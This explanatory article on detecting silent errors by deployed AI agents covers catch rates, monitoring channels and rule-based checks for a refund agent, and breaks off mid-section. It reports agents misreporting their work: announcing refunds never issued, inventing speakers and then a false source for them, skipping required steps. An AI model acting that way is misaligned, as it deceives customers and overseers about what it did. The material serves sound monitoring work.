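# Detecting wrong outputs from deployed AI agents, and measuring how many a detector catches

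## What is a wrong output, and what does it mean to catch one?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools, which are functions that can, for example, look up an order, search a database, send an email or move money. Companies use agents for customer support, sales, research and programming. Ordinary software called the harness gives the model a request, executes each tool call the model outputs, returns the result, and continues until the model writes a final reply. A run is one execution, from the request to the final reply. Its trace is the record of its messages, tool calls, tool results and final reply.

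An agent also acts on outside systems, such as an order database, a payment account or a calendar, and the state of those systems can differ from what its reply claims. In an example from Anthropic's developer guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a flight-booking agent may finish with "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. Engineers at Salesforce also treat an agent's words and actions as separate outputs, and would verify a refund by checking the final state of the system rather than the chat.

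A wrong output is a reply or action that differs from what the task and its rules required. Sometimes the software also crashes or times out, which alerts someone. A silent error is a wrong output that raises no technical error, so ordinary monitoring misses it. Teams add detectors to find silent errors. A detector is anything that reads a run and can flag it as probably wrong. It may be a rule-based check, which applies fixed, written conditions to the trace or the system's state; an LLM judge, which is a second language model that reads the run and assesses whether it was correct; or a trained classifier, which is a small statistical model fitted to labelled runs.

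### How a run can fail without an error

In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) built a simulated support desk whose agent handles refunds using seven tools and a written procedure. The agent must identify the customer, then find the order and the refund policy that applies to it. It may issue a refund only after an eligibility check passes, and only for the amount that check authorised. If the customer is not eligible, the agent must escalate the case instead. Its reply may include only claims that the tool results support. The refund tool checks only that the order exists and has not already been refunded, and that the amount is positive and no larger than the order total. An agent that skips the eligibility check can therefore still issue a refund, which is how Mohammadi expects a real payments interface to behave. If the amount happens to be right, the customer receives the same reply,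 word for word, as after a correct run.

Status codes are not much help in detecting wrong outputs. A web server returns a normal code when it has handled a request and delivered a response, whatever the response contains. Even when a tool fails, the connection may look healthy. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, has two channels for errors. According to Model Context Protocol's *Errors*, a tool error travels inside a successful message, with `isError` set to true, so that the model can read it and recover. Only a protocol error, such as a call to an unknown tool, produces a connection-level error response. A proposed clarification from Model Context Protocol puts API failures, invalid inputs and business-logic errors in the tool channel. Monitoring that counts only failed messages will therefore miss all of these errors, and whether the customer hears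 about them depends on what the model does next.

A language model can turn an upstream error into a plausible false report, which can be worse than producing no output. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes a personal-assistant system that had run continuously since March 2026 and had 4,286 unit tests. A logging bug wrote an HTTP 400 error page into a cache. The language model downstream received the error text in place of news and wrote an industry analysis about a "Hugging Face platform crisis" that never happened. The system sent the analysis to the user as a routine digest, and all the unit tests still passed. Wu calls this behaviour "fail-plausible". The study covers one system, the system's operator wrote it, and an AI model drafted the manuscript, so it is good evidence that such failures happen but not of how often they do.

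Asking the agent whether it has finished is not a reliable check either. In one case from *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), an agent booking a trip said it could see the reservation details, although it had never taken the page snapshot that would have shown them. It then created two real calendar events with a "confirmed" status and told the user that the booking was complete. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) tests this more systematically by having agents report which stage of a task they have reached. Some agents reported completion on tasks they had not finished, while one run on GPT-5.5 succeeded even though both of its mid-task reports named the wrong stage. Newer models also make reporting errors. In one test condition, GPT-6 Astra named its stage correctly at every mid-task checkpoint but only 48.1% of the time at completion.

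### The main kinds of wrong output

Suppose a customer returns a €100 item and the policy withholds a 15% restocking fee, so the correct refund is €85. The agent can get this wrong in at least five ways.

| Kind of wrong output | What the agent does | Refund record afterwards | Reply to the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong content | Refunds €85 and writes that €100 is on its way | Correct | Contradicts the tool results |
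| Action claimed but not done | Writes that the refund has gone through and never issues it | No refund | False |
| Wrong action | Refunds €100 | €15 too much | Possibly accurate |
| Required step skipped | Refunds €85 without the eligibility check | Correct | Accurate |
| Invented fact | Refunds €85 and promises a €10 voucher that no tool has issued | Correct | Partly without any basis |

All five turn up in tests of agents. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) tested agents built on GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 on τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated airline and retail customer service, and compared what each agent had read, said and done. One agent rebooked a passenger correctly but told him that his 11 p.m. flight left at 5 p.m. Another charged $209 after the customer had agreed to $69. A third cited a 48-hour free cancellation window that is not in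 the airline's policy.

In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) uses the term "false success" for cases where the agent says a task is done but the state of the system shows that it is not. His example is an airline agent that announces a $686 refund to the customer's card when the database has no record of one. After a crash, a refusal or a handoff to a human, the customer would at least know that the matter is still open, but false success makes it look resolved. It accounts for close to half of all failures in some simulated settings and very few in others.

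Skipped steps differ from other wrong outputs because everything in the reply may be true, so checking it against the company's records may not reveal the error. *PRISM* (2026), which draws on 35 enterprise agents, describes an agent that proceeds with a customer's request without calling the authentication check. It also describes agents that perform steps in the wrong order, such as asking why a customer wants to cancel before checking whether he can, and agents that skip intermediate steps to reach the end. In these cases, the model has the correct knowledge but does not follow the procedure.

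The boundaries between the kinds of wrong output are partly convention. *ToolFailBench* (2026), a benchmark of tool use, separates agents that ignore a tool's result from agents that add invented data to it. In the refund example, both could show the customer the same wrong figure. The location of the contradiction matters more for detection, because a detector has to read the right place to find it. A check of the refund record can find the missing refund and the excess €15, but not the other three errors, which leave the record correct.

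Errors that leave the end state correct seem to be common. Cao and colleagues found at least one violation of procedure, honesty or the customer's wishes in 27% to 78% of the runs that τ-bench counted as successes, depending on the model and the domain. In one run, the agent looked up a customer, saw that her membership was "regular", and then passed her to a human colleague with a note describing her as a Gold member, as she had falsely claimed to be. The run received full marks because the agent had made the required lookup and left the database unchanged. GPT-5 did most of the grading in the study. The researchers read all 131 airline cases in which it had found a violation in a successful run and agreed with it in about 94% of them. They did not check all the successes it had passed, so the true share of successes with violations could be higher.

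Calling an output wrong also presupposes that someone has specified the right output well. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, after finding a loophole in the policy that served the customer better than the expected answer. Anthropic advises using tasks on which two experts would independently reach the same verdict. Where experts would disagree, their disagreement affects every rate computed from their labels.

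### Detection, attribution and guardrails

Detection is deciding that a run was wrong. Attribution is finding the step that caused the error. A guardrail responds by blocking an action, repairing it or sending the run to a person. People often use one word, such as "monitoring", for all three, and then assume that a product that does one also does the other two.

Detecting the €100 refund that should have been €85 only requires comparing the amount refunded with the amount authorised. Attribution has to establish whether the agent disregarded the eligibility result, the policy tool returned an old version of the policy, or the fee was missing from the response and no code checked for it. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) makes the same point about failed tool calls, which can result from a bad argument by the agent, an outside service that is down, or a malformed response that the agent's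 software never validates. In both examples, different causes produce the same symptom but need different repairs.

Advani points out that research on attribution usually starts from runs already known to have failed. In production, nobody supplies a list of failed runs. A model can also be good at attribution but bad at detection. Mohammadi gave a small language model 400 runs, 300 of them with a deliberately inserted error, and asked it to judge each one. It flagged 397, including all 100 correct runs, so its flags did not help separate faulty runs from correct ones. Yet it named the exact step containing the error in 222 of the 297 faulty runs it flagged. A larger model flagged none of the correct runs and 257 of the faulty ones, but gave the wrong type of error for 74 of those.

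A guardrail depends on detection and adds further constraints, the most important of which is timing. A detector that reads finished traces overnight can list the customers to contact in the morning, but it can't stop a payment made the previous afternoon. To block that payment, the check has to run between the agent's request and the transfer, so every false alarm delays a payment to a customer who was entitled to it.

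### Counting what a detector catches

Suppose a refund agent handles 10,000 runs a month and 500 of them are wrong. A rule flags 395 runs, of which 300 are wrong and 95 are correct.

| | Rule flags the run | Rule passes the run | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run is wrong | 300 | 200 | 500 |
| Run is correct | 95 | 9,405 | 9,500 |
| Total | 395 | 9,605 | 10,000 |

Five rates describe this table:

- The error rate, or prevalence, is the share of all runs that are wrong: 500 of 10,000, or 5%.
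- The flag rate is the share of all runs that the rule flags: 395 of 10,000, or just under 4%.
- The catch rate, which the literature also calls recall or sensitivity, is the share of wrong runs that the rule flags: 300 of 500, or 60%.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of correct runs that the rule flags: 95 of 9,500, or 1%.
- Precision is the share of flagged runs that are in fact wrong: 300 of 395, or 76%.

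Catch rate and precision are easy to confuse because they have the same numerator, 300 runs, but they measure different things and can move in opposite directions. Advani tested a classifier that gives each run a score, so its user can choose how many runs to flag. When it flagged the top 5% of runs, it caught 51% of the false successes with a precision of 72%. When it flagged the top 20%, it caught 89%, but precision fell to 31%. A catch rate means little on its own, since a detector that flags every run has a catch rate of 100%. For detectors that produce a score, researchers often report the AUROC, which is the chance that a random wrong run scores higher than a random correct one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Plain accuracy is a poor substitute because a rule that never flagged anything would be right on 95% of runs, compared with 97% for the rule in the table.

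Precision also depends on how often the agent errs. If the agent improves until only 100 of its 10,000 runs are wrong, the same rule, with the same catch rate and false-alarm rate, flags 60 wrong runs and 99 correct ones, and its precision drops from 76% to 38%. The catch rate and the false-alarm rate don't depend on the mix of runs in the test, which is why Mohammadi, whose test set is three-quarters faulty runs, puts them first.

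The operator of the refund agent sees a dashboard of the 395 flags, not the full table. If staff read through the flags, they learn that 300 were right, which gives the precision. The 200 misses are among the 9,605 runs that the rule passed, and the dashboard doesn't distinguish them from the 9,405 correct ones. If the rule had flagged the same 395 runs, the dashboard would look identical whether the agent had produced 1,000 wrong runs that month, for a catch rate of 30%, or 320, for a catch rate of 94%.

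The arithmetic leaves no way around this. With *e* for the error rate, *c* for the catch rate and *f* for the false-alarm rate,

flag rate = *e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

which here is 0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0395. The dashboard supplies the left-hand side. Reading the flagged runs splits it into its two parts, 0.03 and 0.0095, but 0.03 could be 5% times 60% or 10% times 30%. A falling flag count is ambiguous for the same reason: the agent may be making fewer mistakes, or the rule may be missing more of them. To tell these apart, someone has to look for errors outside the flags, and in this example a person reading unflagged runs at random would get through about 48 of them for every miss.

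## How do teams find out that a deployed agent was wrong?

A team can still learn about errors that no detector flags. A customer complains, a bookkeeper finds two records that don't match, or an engineer opens a trace for another reason and notices a wrong answer. The table compares these channels, along with automated detectors, for an agent that acts on customers' accounts. The delays are approximate because they depend on how each company organises its work.

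| Channel | Errors it exposes | Usual delay | Errors it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceptions and status codes | Crashes, timeouts, rejected requests | Seconds | All silent errors |
| Complaints and corrections | Errors that a user notices and minds enough to report | Minutes to weeks | Errors that the user can't see or benefits from |
| Reopened cases | Problems that the agent closed without solving | Days or weeks | Customers who give up or go elsewhere |
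| Reconciliation with other records | Missing, duplicate or wrong actions | Until the next comparison, often overnight | False statements in the reply, most skipped steps |
| People reading sampled traces | Any kind, if the reader knows the task well | Depends on the reading schedule | Runs outside the sample |
| Automated detectors | Kinds of error that someone built them to find | During the run or soon after | Other kinds, and some of the intended ones |

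### Exceptions, complaints and reopened cases

Exceptions reveal errors the fastest but cover the narrowest range of them. Potts and Sudhof (2026) note in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* that product teams also generally monitor completion rates, response times and user satisfaction scores, and have to supplement them with extensive manual review. These metrics can miss an agent that announces a refund it never issued, because the run completes, probably quickly, and a customer who rates the chat a minute later has no reason to mark it down.

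A team without its own tests depends on complaints. Anthropic describes such teams as waiting for a complaint, reproducing the problem by hand, fixing it and hoping that nothing else has broken. Complaints come from real use and concern something that a customer cared about, but users can only report what they notice. A customer who is told to expect €100 and receives €85 will probably complain. A customer who receives €100 when the policy allowed only €85 has little reason to, and one whose refund went through without the eligibility check has seen nothing unusual.

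*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a taxonomy of failures in interactions between people and agents, includes two obstacles to noticing errors in time. Users may be unable to tell where a piece of information came from or whether any person checked it. An agent may hand back control only after it has begun or finished a consequential action, so even an alert user may object too late.

Potts and Sudhof tried to count how often users stay silent about failures. They had Claude Opus 4.6 label 100,000 English-language ChatGPT conversations from WildChat, a public collection recorded between April 2023 and May 2024. It labelled 62,557 as failures. In 79% of these the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong, in 12% the failure was visible, and 9% were mixed. They conclude that a monitoring system that relies on complaints, corrections and negative sentiment would catch only 12%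 of failures. Counting the mixed cases would raise that to 21%.

The 12% figure is a poor estimate for a deployed agent. In 63% of the sampled conversations, the user wrote only one message, so there was no later message in which to object. In longer conversations, the invisible share fell to 50%. The labelling model worked from a summary of signals in each conversation. It agreed with a second model, GPT-5.4, 94% of the time, but two models can agree and both be wrong. A customer who is missing €85 also has more at stake, and so more reason to come back, than someone who gets a poor answer from a free chatbot.

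Potts and Sudhof also gave 2,000 single-message prompts from the sample to four newer models, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Failure rates fell considerably, but the vast majority of the remaining failures were still invisible. The study design made that second result almost inevitable, because no user read the new replies.

How often people object also depends on how skilled they are with AI. *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026) reports that 85.6% of failures were invisible among the least fluent users, compared with 22.1% among the most fluent, who were more inclined to push back and refine their requests. A company that extends its agent from specialists to the general public could therefore see complaints fall while the error rate stays the same.

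Reopened cases are a delayed form of complaint that a support system can count without anyone reading them. They are particularly useful for detecting false success, in which the agent closes the case, the refund does not arrive, and the customer returns a week later. The count leaves out customers who give up or dispute the charge with their bank, and it includes some who return only to ask another question. In other businesses the consequences take longer to appear. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports an interview with a team whose agents work on insurance claims. The team gets feedback only through real consequences, such as financial losses or delays in approving patients' treatment.

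### Comparing the agent's work with other records

Reconciliation means comparing two records that should agree, as a bookkeeper compares a ledger with a bank statement. For the refund agent, a nightly job could check every refund announced in a reply against the payment system, and every payment against the amount that the eligibility check authorised. The first comparison finds refunds that the agent said it had made but hadn't. The second finds the excess €15, but only after it has been paid out.

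Reconciliation compares two records, and it can miss an agent's error if both came from the agent. If the agent writes the wrong amount in the customer's file and passes the same amount to the payment system, the two records agree and both are wrong. Reconciliation also misses errors that never reach a record, such as when an agent tells a passenger the wrong departure time but the booking is correct.

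### Reading traces: Sentry's conference assistant

People who read whole traces can find errors that don't appear in any other record. Sentry has published a case, but the account is the company's own, and Sentry has a commercial interest in the subject because it makes monitoring software.

In Sentry's *Reading the agent traces is how you make the call* (2026), a developer describes building an assistant to help people plan their visit to the AI Engineer World's Fair, a conference. A router sent each question down either an "info" path or a "search" path. When the developer asked about famous speakers, the router chose the info path. The only data tool on that path, `getTracks`, returns the name, colour and description of each themed conference track, but no speakers. The assistant still replied that Sam Altman and Jensen Huang would be on the main stage. It also named a "Chris Hagen, Founder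 of Stability AI", who is not a real person.

The assistant had invented the speakers, and when the developer asked where Altman's name had come from, it invented a source too. It denied guessing and said it had taken the name from the official conference data by calling `getTracks`, which supposedly listed the speakers for each session.

The agent did call `getTracks`, and the trace listed it. A reader who saw only that list would have thought the answer was based on data, and the run would have passed a rule that required the agent to call a data tool before answering. To find the error, the developer had to open the call and see that it returned tracks but no speakers. The other channels would have been little help, because the agent had changed no record that anyone could reconcile, and an attendee who didn't know the programme might well have believed the names.

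The case is good evidence that a careful reader can find an error in output that looks fine from the outside, but it can't show how common such errors are or how many a reader would miss.

### What teams report doing

Between April and November 2025, Pan and colleagues studied how teams check their agents. They interviewed 20 teams and collected 306 valid survey responses, 86 of them about agents in production or a pilot. The question about checking was in an optional part of the survey, and only 31 respondents with deployed agents answered it. The researchers asked them to select all the methods in their system that "give you confidence your agentic/assistant system is consistently producing high quality outputs", and let them decide what high quality meant.

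Human checking was the most common answer, given by 23 of the 31 respondents (74%). Sixteen (52%) named model-based methods, such as LLM judges, and 13 (42%) named rule-based methods, a difference of three people.

According to the study's abstract, 74% "depend primarily on human evaluation", but respondents could select any number of methods and were not asked which they relied on most. The survey's categories also don't closely match the detectors used in production. The rule-based category covered grammar and syntax checks and domain-specific rules, while automated fact-checking against trusted sources was a separate category. The human category included deliberate attempts to break the system as well as expert review of its output. The researchers found many of their respondents through events at Berkeley and their professional networks. The survey is reasonable evidence that human checking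 was common in this group in 2025, but it did not measure how well any method worked.

Every interviewed team that used an LLM judge paired it with human review. In two cases, the judge scores its confidence in each response, and experts review the low-confidence responses and a random sample of the high-confidence ones. Without that sample, the experts would miss errors in responses the judge was confident about. Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no benchmark, meaning a fixed set of tasks with expected outputs. They relied on user feedback, production monitoring and A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product on live users. Some teams require a person to act on the agent's output before it takes effect. In one, the agent recommends an action and engineers carry it out, so they have a chance to notice an error before it does harm.

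Often no one is clearly responsible for checking an agent's outputs. *AlphaEval* (2026) reports a survey of 27 AI product companies, of which 70.4% rely on developers who do the testing as a side task. A quarter have no explicit evaluation criteria, so two reviewers at the same company could read the same trace and reasonably disagree about whether it was wrong. And 63% have low confidence that updating the model improves their product.

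### The cost of logging and review

A team can only review what it has recorded. In *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) give the example of a bank whose agents take on new clients by verifying identities, pulling credit histories and flagging compliance risks. They argue that storing and processing every model call, reasoning step and tool call would be impractically expensive, and that the records would be held by several parties that do not share them. The claim about expense is hard to assess because the article is an opinion piece and gives no price for the logging. Money alone may not solve the problem of separately held records. If a credit history in the agent's trace looks wrong, the bank may need the supplier's own records to find out why.

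Logging can be simple for a small agent. Sentry's developer turned on input and output recording and attached a conversation identifier to each trace. A colleague working on another agent also logs each user's first message with a link to the trace, so the team can find a conversation by searching for its text. Sentry's software stores the trace next to the errors and performance data from the same request, which helps a reader follow a wrong answer back to an empty query or a bad route.

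Srikumar and Nguyen recommend that companies log selectively and monitor high-risk uses most closely. They cite network security, where engineers may record only one packet in every 1,000. That rate can reveal patterns in heavy traffic, but it is too low for the refund agent. If 500 of the agent's 10,000 monthly runs are wrong, logging one run in 1,000 will capture one wrong run every two months, on average. The team also couldn't look up most of the runs that customers complain about. Keeping a short record of every run and having people read only a sample avoids both problems but takes more storage.

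Human review is harder to scale. At five minutes each, the refund agent's 10,000 traces would take 833 hours to read, or about a month's work for five people. Traces of complicated tasks may take longer. Potts and Sudhof found that thoroughly reviewing a single transcript could require extensive research and was often feasible only with help from an AI model.

Automated detectors reduce how much people have to read, but someone still has to review the alerts. Srikumar and Nguyen compare this work with that of security operations centres, where analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and 71% of staff experience burnout. An alert about a bank's agent may also need careful review, because the reviewer has to decide whether the agent's judgement about a client was defensible or discriminatory.

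Teams can save money by checking outputs in two stages. According to Srikumar and Nguyen, Anthropic cut the computing overhead of its "constitutional classifiers", which detect policy violations in a model's outputs, from 23% to about 1%. It did so by running a light check on all traffic and a more intensive analysis only on the small share that the light check flagged. However, the intensive analysis never runs on errors that the light check misses.

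Reading traces on a schedule, such as once a week, also does little to limit the harm from errors that act quickly. Srikumar and Nguyen mention an internal agent at Meta that, in March 2026, exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours before anyone caught it.

### From a trace to a check

After reading the traces, Sentry's developer kept the cheap model, fixed the routing, tightened the prompt and wrote a check in ordinary code, with no LLM judge. The check fails any answer that names a person who appears in neither the tool's output nor the table of speakers. The developer thinks it might well have caught the invented speakers, but that nobody writes such a check on the first day, before seeing a model make that mistake.

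Other teams also start from reported failures and write tests later. Anthropic advises teams with a live product to turn entries in the bug tracker and support queue into tests, and considers 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures a great start. For its own programming agent, Claude Code, Anthropic relied at first on feedback from employees and outside users, and added formal tests later. *Turning Fails into Features* (Wilinski and Balocco, 2025) describes how Zapier, a workflow-automation company, turns production feedback into reproducible tests for agents that its customers build.

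hamel.dev's *AI Evals* explains that the right way to check for a failure depends on what the failure is, so teams need to name the failure first. Its example is an agent that cancels orders. A few lines of code can check whether the agent waited for the cancellation tool to succeed before telling the customer that the order was cancelled. To check whether the agent was curt with an upset customer, a person or an LLM judge will probably have to read the conversation.

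Checks that teams write in this order cover failures that someone has already seen. InfoQ (2026), reporting on the software conference QCon AI Boston 2026, warns that tests may pass while users run into failures the benchmark never tested. If a team learned of most of its earlier failures from complaints, its checks will concentrate on errors that customers notice and will tend to leave out overpaid refunds and skipped steps.

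Teams can anticipate some failures. Sentry's developer recommends testing the agent on questions that its data cannot answer, and says that such a test would have caught the failure on the question about speakers before launch. This kind of testing covers a whole class of questions, but someone has to think of the class first. It would not catch a figure that an agent miscalculates from data it does have.

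## How do rule-based checks work, and what can they not see?

A rule-based check, such as the one Sentry's developer wrote, always gives the same verdict on the same input, and an engineer can see which condition failed. Anthropic lists speed, low cost and easy debugging among the strengths of these checks. The main weakness it lists is that they can wrongly reject a valid output that doesn't match the expected pattern.

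### What each kind of rule reads

| Kind of rule | What it reads | Condition it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Format and schema | One tool call, or the reply | The tool exists, and the required fields are present and of the right type |
| Loop and retry counter | The list of calls | No call repeats too often, and the run stays under a step limit |
| Completion | The last step | It is a reply with text in it |
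| Required calls | The names of the calls | Every call that the task needs is in the trace |
| Order of steps | The calls, their order and their results | One step succeeded before another began |
| Grounding | The reply and the tool results | Every figure or name in the reply occurs in a tool result |
| Recomputation | A figure and the tool results behind it | The figure equals what code calculates from those results |
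| Shape of tool results | One tool result | It has a form that this tool can return |
| Claim against database | The reply and the live system | The record that the reply mentions exists and agrees with it |
| Text pattern | The wording of the reply | It contains, or avoids, certain phrases |

Schema rules can be strict. *Prefix Executability* (2026), which tests agents call by call, accepts a call only if the tool is available, the arguments fit its schema, any earlier value the call refers to exists and has the right type, and all stated preconditions hold. A call that refunds order 4471 instead of order 4417 can still pass if order 4471 exists and is refundable. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026), a wrong argument that fitted the schema made the agent fail two thirds of the tasks it would otherwise have solved, and agents rarely repeated the call with the correct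 value.

Loop counters detect agents that get stuck without crashing, a problem that CNCF's *You can't debug what you can't see* (2026) describes from several months of running agents in production. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) added a circuit breaker that ended looping runs after 10 steps instead of 30. A high count is only indirect evidence of a wrong output, since an agent that queries a slow payment system five times may be doing the right thing. Dubey's simpler completion check uses five lines of code to test whether the last step is empty or a bare tool call.

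Required-call rules ignore sequence. Anthropic's sample test for a refund agent requires an identity check, a refund of at most 100 and a confirmation, and a run that pays first and checks the customer's identity afterwards contains all three. An order rule adds the sequence. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, write order rules in temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events. One of their examples is

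G(search → F cite)

which means that at every point in the run (G), if the agent calls `search`, it must call `cite` then or later (F). Nobody can declare this rule broken until the run is over, because the agent might still cite its source. "No refund before a passed eligibility check" is different, because the agent breaks it the moment it requests the refund, so a program that tests the rule before each call can stop the payment. *Agents as Software* (2026) illustrates this with an agent that looks up an order, reads the return policy and then requests a refund. The monitor blocks the request because the order's return status is "not shipped" and no step has verified that the goods came back.

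To check grounding, Elkoussy and Perez use text patterns to extract every identifier, file path and number from the final answer, and require each to appear in a tool's output. Dubey's grounding check covers sums of money and also accepts amounts that can be calculated from tool results, so a reply may mention a €15 fee when the tools returned only €100 and €85. Recomputation is stricter because it requires the result of one particular calculation. Dubey uses the tool results an agent received to recalculate the total it states.

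Rules can check the format of tool results before the model reads them. In Wu's personal-assistant system, the model turned a cached error page into a false report. A rule that checked whether the cached text had the normal format of a news item would probably have stopped the error page from reaching the model.

Before a program can compare a claim with a database, it has to find the claim. The simplest way is to search for a phrase such as "has been refunded". This search misses "the money is on its way", and it wrongly matches "once the order has been refunded, you will get an email", which doesn't report a refund. The database lookup runs only when the phrase matches, so even a flawless lookup can't check a claim that the search misses.

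### A refund run under six rules

Suppose that order 4417 contains a kettle for €100 and a toaster for €40, and the customer wants to return the kettle. Kettles carry a 15% restocking fee and toasters carry none. A correct run has six steps:

```
1  get_customer(email)                           -> customer 318
2  lookup_order(4417)                            -> customer 318; kettle 100.00, toaster 40.00
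3  get_policy("kettle")                          -> policy K: fee 15%
4  check_eligibility(4417, "kettle", policy K)   -> eligible, authorised 85.00
5  issue_refund(4417, "kettle", 85.00)           -> done, 85.00
6  reply("Your refund of €85.00 has been issued.")
```

Each of the following rules fires if its condition is false:

```
completion        the last step is a reply, and its text is not empty

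required calls    get_customer, lookup_order, get_policy and
                  check_eligibility all occur

order             for each issue_refund:
                      an earlier check_eligibility for the same order
                      and item returned "eligible"

recomputation     for each issue_refund:
                      amount == item price * (1 - fee)
                      # price from lookup_order, fee from get_policy

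grounding         for each number in the reply:
                      the number occurs in the request or in a tool result

claim/database    if the reply matches "refund .* issued" or "has been refunded":
                      the payments table holds a refund for this order, and
                      its amount equals the refund amount in the reply
```

The correct run passes all six. Now change one thing at a time.

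| Change to the run | Completion | Required calls | Order | Recomputation | Grounding | Claim/database |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skips the eligibility check and refunds €85 | – | fires | fires | – | – | – |
| Refunds €100 and tells the customer so | – | – | – | fires | – | – |
| Adds "A courier will collect the kettle tomorrow morning" | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Reads the toaster's policy, refunds €100 and tells the customer so | – | – | – | – | – | – |

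When the agent skips the eligibility check, two rules fire. The other four do not fire, because the amount is right and the payment exists. If the agent runs the check after paying, only the order rule fires.

Only recomputation detects the €100 refund. It passes the grounding rule because the figure is in the order record, and it passes the claim/database rule because the reply agrees with the payments table. If the agent had paid €100 but written €85, it would also have triggered the claim/database rule.

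The courier is made up, but the sentence contains no number and claims no refund, so none of the six rules tests it. Mohammadi added four false promises to otherwise correct replies: this courier, a replacement arriving on Tuesday, a cancelled subscription and a €10 voucher. Only the voucher would trigger the grounding rule here. A €15 voucher would pass, because 15 appears in the trace as the restocking percentage and the rule doesn't check what a number refers to.

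In the last row, the agent reads a real policy for the wrong item. The eligibility tool receives this policy, which has no fee, and authorises €100. The recomputation rule takes its fee from the same policy and also arrives at €100. The company loses €15, as in the second row, and the payment record and reply are identical in the two cases, but only the second row triggers a rule.

Some teams will want one number instead of six verdicts. Elkoussy and Perez give each rule a weight and compute a compliance score:

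score = 1 − (total weight of the violated rules) / (total weight of all rules)

With equal weights, the run that skipped the check scores 0.67, the run that refunded the wrong amount scores 0.83, and the last two runs score 1. The designer chooses the weights, and a poor choice can let several trivial passes hide a serious violation.

### Errors that leave the rule's input unchanged

The rules in the table miss errors for two reasons. The first is logical. A rule's verdict depends only on the data it reads, so if a wrong run and a correct run look the same in that data, the rule must give both the same verdict. It either passes both and misses the error, or flags both and raises a false alarm on the correct run. The rule can only distinguish the two runs if it reads other data, because rewriting its condition doesn't change what it reads.

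Skipping the eligibility check, for example, changes neither the reply nor the payments table, so no rule that reads only those two can detect it. Elkoussy and Perez give a similar example from an agent that answers questions about code. In one run, the agent searches the files and reads them before answering. In another, it gives the same answer from the model's memory without opening a file. A check of the answer gives both runs the same result, but answering from memory will produce errors without warning once the code no longer matches that memory.

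Even a rule that reads the whole trace has this limit. Suppose the order system returns an outdated price of €90 for a kettle that cost the customer €100. The agent refunds €76.50, which is 85% of €90. If the kettle had cost €90, the trace would be identical and the refund would be correct. Dubey likewise says that nobody can detect a wrong but well-formed number from the trace alone, so the check needs an outside reference. In this case, the record of the customer's original card payment would be enough.

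### Violations nobody wrote down

The trace does contain evidence of the toaster error. The customer asked about a kettle and the agent looked up the policy for a toaster, but none of the six rules compares the two items. A seventh rule could catch the error by requiring the item in `get_policy` to match the item in `issue_refund`. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* recommends comparing a call's arguments with the request, for example by checking the city or patient that the user named. In its tests, such a check separated runs with a deliberately inserted wrong argument from clean runs, but this was partly a result of how the tests were constructed, so it only suggests a direction for further work.

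A rule to catch the invented courier promise is harder to write. A team could require a courier booking whenever the reply mentions a courier, and a voucher call whenever it mentions a voucher, but the next invented promise might be an extended warranty. Because replies are free text, no list of rules can cover every promise an agent might invent.

Written procedures also leave things out. An experienced refund clerk might check a customer's fourth return in a month more carefully, even though the handbook doesn't mention frequent returns. Cao and colleagues exclude such unwritten expert norms from their evaluation method because nobody has specified them. Even when a norm is in the handbook, someone has to translate it into conditions. *MANTRA* (2026) generates checks from a procedure document and treats a run as compliant if it passes all of them, but notes that this inference holds only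 in an ideal world where the checks perfectly represent the document's intent.

### Correct runs that a rule rejects

Mohammadi's eight original rules did not detect an agent that looked up the order a second time when it should have read the policy, so he added a ninth that required the exact sequence of steps in the scripted procedure. It caught all 50 seeded faults of this type and raised no false alarms on the 100 clean runs. This result was close to inevitable, because the same script had produced the clean runs.

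He then let a language model drive the agent for 60 runs. The original rules passed 47 of them, and the sequence rule flagged 27 of those 47. The agent escalated the case more than once in 25 of the 27, escalated without checking eligibility in 17, and looked up the customer twice in two, with some runs doing more than one of these. Looking up a customer twice is harmless, and a second escalation may only annoy a colleague. The 17 are debatable because an escalation moves no money, but the procedure reserves it for customers who are not eligible, and the agent hadn't established that these customers weren't. A looser rule that allowed extra calls still flagged all 17. Passing the original rules also doesn't prove that the 47 runs were correct, so 27 is an upper limit on the number of false alarms.

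A rule about the final state can also be too strict. Cao and colleagues describe a τ-bench task in which a customer wants to cancel a flight because of a family emergency, but her ticket allows neither cancellation nor changes. The agent refuses both and offers her a new booking for $186, which the airline's policy permits, and she accepts. The task's designers had expected only refusals, so its database check penalises any change to the records, and the booking would have cut the run's score from full marks to zero. The run kept full marks only because the simulated customer ended the conversation as she accepted, before the agent could make the booking. The task also has two narrower conditions, that the agent must not cancel or change the existing reservation, and these would have allowed the new booking.

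In both examples, the rule accepts only one route or result when others would also be acceptable. *Prefix Executability* avoids this by checking whether each call was possible at the time, rather than comparing the run to a reference sequence, because many tasks allow several valid orders. MANTRA's checks accept any trace that contains certain calls, avoids others and keeps dependent steps in order. *MobilePA-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that plan tasks on mobile phones, assigns each task a type of check in advance. It compares the sequence of calls only where the task requires a particular one. Where several routes lead to the same valid outcome, it compares the change in the database with the expected change and rejects destructive or unrelated writes.

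The expected answer may also be wrong. An audit in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* found that the expected answer contradicted the user's query in 38% of the tasks that could be verified. A rule that checks outputs against such an answer flags agents that did what the user asked.

### What a check of the end state misses

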